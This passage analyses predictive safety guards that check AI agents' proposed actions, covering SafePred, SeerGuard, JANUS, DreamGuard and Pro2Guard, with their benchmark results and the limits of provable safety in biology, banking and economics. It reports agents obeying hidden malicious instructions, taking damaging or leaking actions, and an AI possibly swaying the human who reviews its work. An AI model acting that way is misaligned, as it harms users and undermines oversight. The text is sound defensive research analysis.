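Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SAFEPRED* of the harm they want to prevent. An agent is setting up a Python project that needs a different version of Python from the one on the computer. The careful solution is a virtual environment, a separate installation for that project alone. If the instructions don't mention one, the agent may change the version that the whole system uses. The project then runs, so a guard that considers only the immediate result would probably approve the change. But other programs may depend on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the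 system.

SafePred, their guard, works in four steps:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of policies and merges the duplicates. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action. The world model reads the action, the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. It then writes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change, and a long-term prediction of whether the action will help the task, obstruct it or do something irreversible.
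3. The same model compares both predictions with the policies, lists any violations and produces a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published examples, the agent acts. Otherwise the guard explains the problem and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else.

For the Python project, the short-term prediction might be that the terminal will show the new version number. The long-term prediction should be that other programs will stop working, and the guard could then suggest a virtual environment. SafePred does not simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations of a changing screen unreliable.

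In one of their published cases, the world model made a prediction about the agent as well as the computer. The agent had written a script and was about to run it with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt, and rated the action's risk at 0.8. After receiving the guard's advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

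The same model produces the predictions and the verdict in a single response. If its predictions leave out the programs that need the old Python version, its verdict won't account for them either.

### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. They used 100 OS-Harm tasks on a desktop computer, where an agent may misbehave by itself or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. In the 84 WASP tasks, the hidden instructions are on websites. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt and with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against policies without predicting their consequences:

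| | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Compliant runs on WASP rose from 46 to 82 out of 84, and task completion rose as well. But Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, so this result is weak evidence about foresight.

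The evidence on delayed harm comes from 44 of the OS-Harm tasks. Without any guard, the agent followed policy in 41 of them (93.2 per cent), which left little room for improvement. With SafePred, it followed policy in all 44. If three failures fell at random among two sets of 44 runs, all three would be in the unguarded set about 12 per cent of the time, so this difference could easily be chance. With the general safety prompt, which involves no prediction, the agent also followed policy in all 44 tasks, but it completed only one.

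The paper reports that SafePred completed 35.0 per cent of these long-term tasks, against 22.7 per cent with no guard. The 35.0 figure appears to be a mistake, because it is also the completion rate for all 100 tasks. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, including 24 of the 56 short-term tasks (42.9 per cent), which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25 per cent. The unguarded agent completed 10 long-term tasks. The long-term figure for tasks that were both completed and compliant, 34.0 per cent, also repeats the overall result.

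A language model also judged whether each run followed policy, so a run counts as safe if the guard and the judge both overlook a consequence. On WASP, fixed rules decided whether the agent had completed its task, but on OS-Harm a language model judged this too. Chen and colleagues took the guard's policies from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so SafePred had a better description of the rules than a guard would usually have in a new setting.

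Chen and colleagues also tested the guards on labelling individual steps from recorded WASP runs. SafePred labelled 90.6 per cent correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent. A third guard without prediction scored 89.4 per cent and wrongly flagged fewer safe steps than SafePred. Prediction therefore made almost no difference on this test, though it should matter least for attacks that cause immediate harm.

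The full system used nearly twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) as an unguarded agent and took about three times as long. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller guard on about 1,400 examples of larger models' predictions. It scored 94.0 per cent for compliance on OS-Harm, compared with 95.0 per cent for the general safety prompt. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this result doesn't establish that the smaller guard would work on unfamiliar tasks.

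### What other guards predict

Later guards differ in what they predict and how far ahead. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads a phone screenshot and a proposed action, describes the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. The model predicts words rather than images because it matters whether a payment page will open, but usually not where each pixel will be. The same model also screens the user's request before the agent starts.

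Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They combined the results into weighted scores, from which the separate rates can be calculated. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks carried out from about 37 to 13 per cent. It also cut the share of low-risk tasks completed from about 92 to 65 per cent.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard called Vanguard to read an agent's run so far, summarise how the rest of the run will probably go, and then judge whether the run is safe. Training rewarded summaries partly for resembling what happened next and partly for leading to the right verdict. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on computers, the attack success rate fell from 84.2 per cent without a guard to 7.5 per cent with Vanguard. On AgentDojo, a test with malicious instructions in the agent's data, it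 fell from 16.6 to 5.4 per cent, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as it did without the guard.

Prediction was harder early in a run. When Vanguard could read only the first quarter of each run, attacks succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 7.2 per cent when it could read the whole run.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts an action's effects as numbers rather than text. It summarises the run so far as a fixed-length list of numbers and trains a small neural network to calculate the list that will follow a proposed action. Two further networks use the new list to estimate the risk of immediate harm and the risk that harm is building up over several steps. In the paper's example of the second kind, an agent publishes a confidential file through operations that each look routine. It finds the internal file, moves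 it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it.

This design is fast, at about 25 milliseconds per check, but people can't read its predictions. Lin and colleagues tested it on SafetyDrift, which covers risks that build up gradually. The guard stopped 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps before the first harmful action, and wrongly stopped 3.7 per cent of safe runs. These percentages match 26 out of 27 unsafe runs and 1 out of 27 safe ones, so the test was small.

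DreamGuard sets its threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the rate of false refusals. It records the highest risk score in each of *n* safe runs, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 safe runs and an α of 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score, and a new safe run from the same source has about a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. The method does not limit missed harms, because the calculation uses no unsafe runs. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the old ones. When Lin and colleagues kept the same thresholds for AgentDojo, DreamGuard wrongly stopped 29.4 per cent of safe runs.

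Pro2Guard, also called ProbGuard, is the closest of these systems to the probabilistic shields for Pac-Man. Like those shields, it uses probabilistic model checking. According to Lin and colleagues, people define a set of safety states by hand, and the system estimates the probability of a future violation from each one. Suppose the states record whether an agent has read a confidential file, copied it to a shared folder or created a public link to it. If the agent copies the file 20 per cent of the time after reading it, and creates a link 30 per cent of the time after copying it, the risk of a public link is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent after reading and 30 per cent after copying. A gate with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the agent to read the file but not to copy it.

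People can inspect every state and probability in such a model. But somebody has to choose the states for each kind of work, and the calculation leaves out any harm those states don't cover, such as the agent emailing the file.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred as a rival to their own system. On SafetyDrift, it flagged 37.0 per cent of unsafe runs and 44.4 per cent of safe ones, so the runs it flagged were, if anything, more likely to be safe than the runs it didn't flag. The same happened on ASSE-Security, though on two other benchmarks it flagged far more unsafe runs than safe ones. These results may understate SafePred's usefulness, because researchers rarely get the best out of a competitor's system and counting warnings doesn't measure the effect of SafePred's advice to the agent. Even so, SafePred's near-perfect compliance on its own benchmarks doesn't carry over to every other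 benchmark.

### How accurate the predictions are

A guard can reduce violations even if its predictions are poor, so its predictions are worth testing separately. Yu and colleagues did this with yes-or-no questions about a phone's next screen. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2 per cent correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 83.2 per cent for people. Guessing would score about 50 per cent if the two answers were equally common. Errors accumulate from step to step, so a model that predicted each screen with 76 per cent accuracy would get five in a row right only about a quarter of the time.

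Better prediction does not necessarily improve a model's judgement of risk. Yu and colleagues compared three versions of one model on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings of phone use. The original recognised 65 of the unsafe recordings. A version trained only to predict phone screens was slightly better at prediction but recognised 52. SeerGuard's version, trained on both prediction and safety, recognised 81, but its scores imply that it also flagged 41 of the safe recordings.

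*From Word to World* (2026) examined when language models are useful as text-based world models. According to the summary by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, the models' usefulness depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the possible behaviour they have covered. A shop's website with a few kinds of page should therefore be easier to predict than a desktop computer with hundreds of programs. Coverage is a particular problem for an approval gate, because destructive actions are rare in ordinary records and an agent's search can favour actions the model gets wrong.

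Zhao and colleagues measured how well language models predict risk several steps ahead. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the agent's next action, and asked them to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The models predicted up to six actions ahead in office tasks and up to three in household tasks.

Overall accuracy often stayed high while recall, the share of rule-breaking actions that a model identified, was weak. This can happen when violations are rare. If 10 actions in 100 break a rule, a model that always predicts "safe" is 90 per cent accurate but has a recall of zero. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, but Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly steady recall when it predicted each later action directly.

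Some of this difficulty arises because a model can't judge the fourth action without predicting what the agent will do before it. The Python example doesn't require that prediction, because the harm there follows from the first action whatever the agent does next. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can't reliably predict an agent's later violations, but weaker evidence about how well they predict the delayed effects of the action they are judging.

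### Optional advice and compulsory checks

Zhao and colleagues then compared three setups. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could consult a world model but was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a gate based on SafePred's design blocked actions whose predicted risk was too high, and the agent had to propose something else.

They tried each arrangement with four acting models in two environments, HarnessAudit, which simulates digital office work, and IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks. Normally the same model both acted and predicted. The office safety score starts at 100 and loses points for breaking rules about tools, files and the flow of information. Each cell gives the results for no prediction, optional advice and compulsory checks, in that order:

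| Acting model | Office safety score | Office task completion score | Household tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

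Compulsory checks raised the office safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but GLM lost 8.4 points of task completion and GPT lost 4.7. In the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely under compulsory checks, and the other three completed fewer.

The checks also multiplied the average number of tokens per task by about 6.3 in the office and 3.2 in the household.

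Giving models the option to consult a predictor achieved little. They consulted it in only 25 to 47 per cent of office tasks. They usually changed their next action after consulting it, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in at most 20 per cent of cases. In three published examples, an agent prepared an action, then treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation that it could proceed. The evaluator recorded a violation in two of those runs.

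Small differences in these results are weak evidence of an effect. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor when it was optional, yet its share of tasks completed safely was 5.5 points lower than without the option. Either the offer of a tool changed its behaviour or this is ordinary variation between runs. Qwen's safety score also varied across three sets of office runs without any prediction, at 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. The gains of 8 and 10 points from compulsory checks are harder to explain as variation between runs.

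A gate can approve an action even after its hazard has been identified. In one household case, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The agent then proposed pouring again, although nothing relevant in the room had changed. The world model's second assessment still identified the strip as live, but described pouring as central to the task and the hazard as manageable with care. It put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate approved the action, and the run failed its safety check. A verifier with a written rule against pouring water beside a live strip would have blocked both attempts.

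### Foresight or obstruction

A gate that blocks many actions will prevent some violations even if its predictions are poor. To find out how much the predictions' content matters, Zhao and colleagues altered it during office tasks with compulsory checks.

One version of the experiment replaced the world model's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Compared with the real explanations, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by 3.46 points to 88.6 and lowered its task completion by 10.5 points to 71.9. The gate still used the world model's original verdict on each action, so the result does not show that the predictions were useless. However, the agent no longer learned why the gate had blocked its action or what to do instead. This suggests that the explanations helped the agent finish its work but did not make it safer. The 3.46-point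 difference is not much larger than the variation between Qwen's unguarded runs, and unrelated text raised the safety score for GLM but lowered it for Gemini.

Another version reversed the verdicts, so the gate blocked what the world model considered safe and approved what it considered risky. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with results from a sandbox. In this table, each cell gives the safety score followed by the task completion score:

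| Acting model | No prediction | Real predictions | Inverted predictions | Sandbox results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With every model, the inverted predictions produced the highest safety score in the table. Most actions in an office task are harmless, so an inverted gate blocks most of what the agent tries. The safety score deducts points only for violations, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to commit one, such as sending a file to the wrong person. A high safety score alone therefore doesn't show that a guard can predict what an action will do.

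The real predictions may have done more than obstruct the agent. With them, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of task completion. Inverting them added another 5 points of safety but lowered completion by nearly 69 points. A gate that improves safety with so little loss of completion is probably blocking the right actions more often than chance would. For GLM, which gained 10.1 points of safety and lost 8.4 of completion, obstruction could explain more of the gain. A gate that blocked the same number of actions at random would help separate the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one.

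Xiong and colleagues provide evidence that the content of a prediction can affect a guard's verdicts. They trained one version of their guard without the prediction task, and its average attack success rate across three benchmarks was 14.9 per cent, against 7.2 per cent for the full version. With the version trained without prediction, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks on AgentDojo (52.6 per cent, against 68.0 per cent with the full version), so the full version's lower attack rate was not merely the result of blocking more actions. When they gave the full guard a summary of what actually happened next, the attack success rate fell further, to 5.2 per cent, so the guard's verdicts depended on what the summary contained.

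Training could explain the difference between these results. Xiong and colleagues rewarded their guard for writing predictions that led to correct verdicts, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose models without such training. But Xiong and colleagues trained their guard on simulated runs labelled by another language model, and the two studies also altered different things. Xiong and colleagues changed the information that the guard used to reach its verdict, while most of Zhao and colleagues' alterations kept the verdict the same and changed what the agent was told. The two studies are compatible if predictions help a guard decide what to block but do less to help the agent choose safely afterwards.

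### Replacing the prediction with a sandbox

For the sandbox results in the table, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state and applied the available safety checks to the outcome. This removes the language model's errors in predicting an action's immediate effect. If those errors were the main weakness of predictive guards, the safety scores should have risen clearly.

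Gemini scored 10.2 points higher on safety with sandbox results than with real predictions, and completed slightly more of its tasks. Safety hardly changed for Qwen and GLM, and Qwen's task completion fell by 4.1 points. Violations still occurred with all three models.

A correct result for one action covers only that action. For example, an agent might safely save a confidential summary in a folder and share the folder three steps later. A gate should refuse the sharing, but it can only do that if its checks include the relevant rule and the sandbox copy contains enough information to apply it. The scores don't separate the remaining violations that came from missing checks from those that came from actions the gate didn't examine.

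The sandbox is also limited, like any one-step check, to an action's immediate effects. It would show that the new Python version had installed correctly, but would reveal the damage to other programs only if the guard also tried to run them. A language model might have learned from its training data that this change often causes trouble, so its long-term predictions could help the guard choose what to test in the sandbox. On a live website that nobody can copy, there is no sandbox result to correct those predictions.

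## Living things, people and economies

Nobody can copy a patient, a crowd of readers or an economy to test an action first, so a checker for actions that affect them has to rely on prediction. These are also the areas where people most want such checks. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include an agent that diagnoses diseases using a model of the human body, one that screens orders for DNA, and one that proposes ways to stabilise the climate.

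Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, claiming that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. They want drones, laboratory machines and AI chips to refuse any action without a proof of safety. Secure hardware in each device would check the proof before the device could act. An untrusted AI could write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program of about 300 lines can check proofs in any area of standard mathematics.

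### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that guarantees of this kind will not be available in the near term for the threats people worry about most. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", replied at length.

Dickson's first premise is that biology has no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. He argues that a checker would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to show that it is harmless. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, which was close to the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so one year would take about 10¹⁸ simulations of that size, even if human cells were as simple and never affected one another.

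Omohundro replied that the relevant physics is known. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers then use simpler models of fluids, metals and circuits, which they can justify from the physics underneath and from experiments. Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* has the energy

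E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

where *v* is its speed and *x* its distance from rest. This energy never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/*k*) from rest, however long anyone waits.

The spring is a good counterexample to the claim that long predictions need long simulations. But the proof works because the spring's energy limits the quantity that the specification is about. Nobody knows of a quantity in the human body that is easy to calculate and stays within fixed limits only while the person is healthy.

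The second premise concerns the data that a prediction must start from, even with perfect rules. Dickson doubts that anyone can measure a living thing in enough detail. In 2024 scientists at Google published a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a map of a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and it would show only how that one brain was wired. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors among their unsolved problems and suggest comparing several sensors to detect false readings. This would help catch a hacked camera, but it wouldn't make a brain easier to measure.

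Dickson's third premise is that proofs are about symbols and don't cover the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk on such missions, so a perfect proof would not have reduced the other four-fifths. He adds that the owner of a "provably safe" DNA synthesizer can't easily tell whether the machine is the one the proof describes.

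Tegmark and Omohundro partly concede this. They list as an open problem how to limit the error from treating a physical machine as a computation, and they propose hardware that erases its secret keys when somebody tampers with it. Omohundro's main reply was that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify existing ones. This reply is strong for locks, chips and laboratory machines, but weaker for the human body, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

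*Provably safe systems* also argues that anything safe must have a proof of its safety. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every world that fits them. The paper concludes that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. That is reasonable when the axioms describe every state and step of the computer. But the axioms for a living body leave a great deal open, so a harmless DNA sequence could lack a proof simply because it would harm some imaginary body consistent with everything biologists know. A gate that required a proof would wrongly refuse the sequence.

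I think Dickson is right about bodies and minds, and Omohundro is right about devices. They disagree less than it first seems, because Omohundro's proposal in 2024 was less ambitious than the one in the 2023 paper. The paper describes a hypothetical design system that makes only molecules "provably safe for humans", but in his replies Omohundro said that working out which DNA sequences are safe was not among the first things he was proposing.

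### When known laws don't give a usable prediction

In an epidemic, knowing the rules may help little without precise numbers. The basic rule is multiplication. If each infected person infects 1.1 others on average, one case leads to about 7 new cases in the twentieth round of infection, compared with about 190 if each infects 1.3. A checker that had the right rule but could place the rate only between 1.1 and 1.3 would therefore be uncertain about the number of new cases by a factor of 28. The rate also depends on how often people meet and whether they stay at home when ill, which in practice cannot be calculated from the laws of physics.

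A model of an infection in a human body also has none of the advantages of the F-16's recovery model, such as having few variables, predicting only a short time ahead and ending in a safe state.

### Predicting what a change to a gene will do

Machine learning might find usable rules in biological data without starting from physics. Researchers have tested this on the fairly narrow question of what happens inside a cell when someone changes the activity of one or two genes. Biologists call a gene's level of activity its *expression*, and changing one gene's expression often changes the expression of many others.

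*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, large networks already trained on data from a great many cells. The first test used data from an experiment in which biologists raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human cancer cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs.

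The study compared the models with two simple rules. One always predicts that nothing changes. The other adds the effects of changing each gene alone. For example, if raising gene A increases the expression of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and raising gene B increases it by 3, the rule predicts an increase of 5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the addition rule.

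Adding the separate effects of two changes can't predict an *interaction*, in which the two together do something that those effects don't suggest. A safety check would particularly need to catch interactions, because a pair of changes could be dangerous even if each was harmless alone. Interactions occurred in 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. None of the models was better at finding them than the rule that always predicts no change. That rule can find some because, wherever the separate effects are large, its prediction is far from their sum. The models rarely predicted that a pair would have more than the combined effect of its parts, and were seldom right when they did.

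In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that were never changed in their training data. None consistently beat the average of the training results or a simple linear formula. The best method was a linear formula that also used the results of gene changes in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of cell data helped only a little. As with the deleted temporary folders in the first section, records of what happened after an intervention seem to be more useful than a much larger number of ordinary observations.

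Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other researchers have found much the same. On the ten datasets in the *Systema* benchmark, simple averages did about as well as three established methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple method outperformed the leading deep-learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how an untested group of cells will respond to a stimulus.

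These results contradict some earlier claims. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, reported that its model beat the alternatives. For single genes, it compared the model with an older deep-learning model, a rule that predicts no change, and a method that spreads each effect through an estimated network of genes. This comparison did not include the average of the training results, which later proved hard to beat.

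The question is still open. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that newer benchmarks have found some measures on which foundation models do better, and recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use. Anyone running a gate would need to know how often a model misses a dangerous change, which can't be worked out from its average error over 1,000 genes. Even a perfect score would only mean that the model could predict gene activity in a dish of cells. Judging whether the change would make a person ill would require a further, harder prediction.

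### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order make such decisions every day. Many run software that compares each ordered sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, an employee looks at the order and who placed it.

The comparison is a form check, because it uses only the letters in the order. It is useful because similar sequences usually do similar things in a cell, but it can flag harmless orders and miss dangerous ones. A dangerous bacterium shares many genes with its harmless relatives, including genes for routine tasks like digesting sugar, so an order can match one of these genes and pose no danger. Sequences that look different can also do the same thing. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that updates to the software then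 caught most of them.

A consequence check would instead predict what the ordered DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one whose world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. An AI system would have to show that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. In principle this would correct both kinds of error. But the model would have to predict a sequence's effects on a whole human body, and current models struggle to predict even the effects of two genes on a single type of cell. The risk also depends on what the customer plans to do, which can't be inferred from the sequence.

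Omohundro's suggestion is much easier to carry out. A synthesizer would make only sequences that a government database or a review committee had approved with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine obeys this rule. However, the machine would check only the signature, because people would already have judged the effects. The proof would therefore show that the machine makes nothing without approval, while the safety of what it makes would depend on the committee.

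Biologists constantly order sequences that nobody has made before, and waiting for a signature on each one would delay their work. If the committee approved new orders by their similarity to old ones, it would bring back the errors of the present software.

### How a message affects the world

A message has almost all of its effects through the people who read it. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors and enough cash to repay 1,000 of them in a day. An AI assistant drafts a notice to tell them all that the bank will replace its payment system at the weekend. Depositors would normally give this little thought, but in a week of rumours about failing banks, some might take it as a sign of trouble and withdraw their money. If more than 1,000 do so in a day, the bank runs out of cash.

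The notice is the same in both weeks, just as the command to delete "old-drafts" was the same on every machine. A checker could look at the disk to see where a link pointed, but to predict the notice's effects it would need to know what 10,000 people believe and whom they talk to.

Designers could avoid modelling readers' minds by requiring the notice to be safe whatever its readers do, which would extend the method that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for pedestrians. That method can work on a road because there is a limit to how fast a person can run, whatever he or she is thinking.

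For the depositors, the widest set allows any number from 0 to 10,000 to withdraw their money. The bank fails in some of those cases, so the gate refuses the notice. It would also refuse a birthday greeting, and even sending nothing would count as unsafe, because depositors are just as able to withdraw their money in either case.

If the designers narrow the set by assuming that at most 500 people will withdraw their money on any day, the gate now approves the notice. It would also approve a message that the bank is about to collapse, because the limit of 500 applies to every message. Designers who object that this message would obviously cause a run are using knowledge about readers that the model doesn't contain.

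Let B be the set of things readers might do. If B is the same for every message, the gate must give every message the same verdict. The gate can distinguish between messages only if the model uses a set B(*m*) that depends on the message *m*. But the claim that readers of *m* will stay within B(*m*) is a claim about the message's effects, which the check was supposed to establish.

The wide set becomes useful if something other than psychology limits the harm. If the bank allows each depositor to withdraw no more than £50 a day, all 10,000 can take out at most £500,000. A bank that keeps that much cash can send any message without running out that day. The proof depends on the withdrawal limit and covers only the cash. Readers could still be frightened, or sell their shares in the bank.

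### How well models predict people's responses

If designers can't prove what belongs in B(*m*), they can try to estimate it. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people, and their predictions are better than one might expect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 Americans. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

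That figure is for group averages. In 2025 Peng, Gui and colleagues tested predictions about individuals using "digital twins", language models given detailed records of particular people's earlier answers. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2.

A safety check often needs to account for the few people who respond very differently from everyone else, while a company choosing between two advertisements needs only the average response. Suppose a message helps most readers slightly but seriously harms 1 in 10,000, or 100 people if a million read it. The survey experiments had about 1,500 participants each, and six out of seven experiments of that size wouldn't include anyone who would be harmed. A model could therefore predict the results of every experiment perfectly and still miss the harm.

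The experiments also tested messages that researchers had written to study people. An AI system that searches for the most effective message may find one unlike any of these, and the model's predictions are least reliable for such messages.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In an economy, people respond to the rules as well as to individual messages. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to past behaviour can become wrong because a government acts on it. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

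The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms find that they can sell at higher prices while still paying the wages they agreed earlier, so they hire more workers. For many years everyone has expected inflation of 2 per cent. An economist who looks at those years will find that whenever inflation was 4 per cent, unemployment was 4 per cent instead of 5.

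An AI system that advises the central bank now proposes to hold inflation at 4 per cent permanently. The checker's model, built from the past data, predicts permanently lower unemployment, so the gate approves the proposal. Unemployment falls at first. Then workers notice that prices keep rising by 4 per cent and ask for higher wages, expected inflation rises to 4 per cent, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent, while inflation remains higher than before.

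The model left out expected inflation because it never changed in the data, just as the water tank's model left out the temperature. But here the policy itself changes the missing variable, while the heater had nothing to do with the AI system's actions. The model was therefore accurate only until someone used it to set policy.

Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions, since their aims and information may stay the same when the policy changes. In the example, a model with a rule for how people form expectations would predict that the benefit is temporary. This is an improvement, but economists then have to know the rule, and their evidence for it still comes from how people behaved under earlier policies.

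A forecast can also change behaviour when people hear it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads each morning. Road A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. Yesterday 500 drivers used each road, so A took 20 minutes and B took 30. If a navigation app tells everyone that A is 10 minutes faster, and they all believe it, A will take 30 minutes, B will be almost empty, and the forecast will be wrong because people followed it.

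The app can do better by looking for a forecast that remains true after drivers respond to it. If 750 drivers take A and 250 take B, both roads take 25 minutes and nobody gains by switching. This works if the app knows how drivers will respond, but some may not believe the forecast.

If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is sound, depositors leave their money there and the bank survives. If the forecaster announces that the bank will fail, they all withdraw their money and it fails. A monitor that compared forecasts with events would find no error in either case, even though the second forecast caused the failure. An accurate forecast is therefore not always safe to act on or publish.

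Tegmark and Omohundro hope to manage society partly through automatic contracts that make people and AI systems pay for the harm they do to others. They say that networks of such contracts could eliminate situations in which everyone loses by acting selfishly. Secure hardware might well guarantee that a contract charges the amount it specifies. But any prediction that the charge will make people behave better depends on how they respond to a new rule, so it is open to Lucas's objection.

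### Checking the first step and leaving the rest to people

Designers can avoid most of these predictions if the gate checks only a limited physical or digital step and people judge what happens after it. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements that are easy to specify, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

| Action | What a gate could establish | What people would still have to judge |
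|---|---|---|
| Making DNA | The machine makes only sequences with a valid signature | Whether an approved sequence is safe |
| Writing to depositors | The notice goes once, to the listed addresses, with no account details in it | How readers will respond |
| Trading shares | The system never sells more than £1 million of shares in a day | How other traders will respond |

The gate's part can be exact, and it prevents some serious accidents, such as sending every customer's balance to every other customer. The division also makes clear which predictions nobody has proved.

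The people in the last column have to make the same difficult predictions, without a proof and often in a hurry. A banker may remember the last time a harmless-looking notice caused a panic, which is an advantage over a model built without such examples. But if an AI system drafts 500 notices a day, the banker will soon approve most of them after a glance. If the system also writes the explanation for each notice, it can influence the banker who is supposed to check it.

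Trying an action on a small scale can replace some of the guesswork, as it does in medicine. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with drug regulation, in which a company has to prove to experts that a drug meets safety standards. But that proof consists mainly of trials, first on a few people and then on more, because nobody trusts a model to predict what a new drug will do. The trials provide a statistical limit, like the one from the warehouse robot's supervised trips, rather than a theorem.

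An AI system's actions could go through similar stages. The bank could send its notice to 100 depositors and wait a day. This trial would reveal bad wording that worries a fifth of readers. But if the notice seriously harms 1 reader in 10,000, the trial would have only a 1 per cent chance of including anyone who is harmed.

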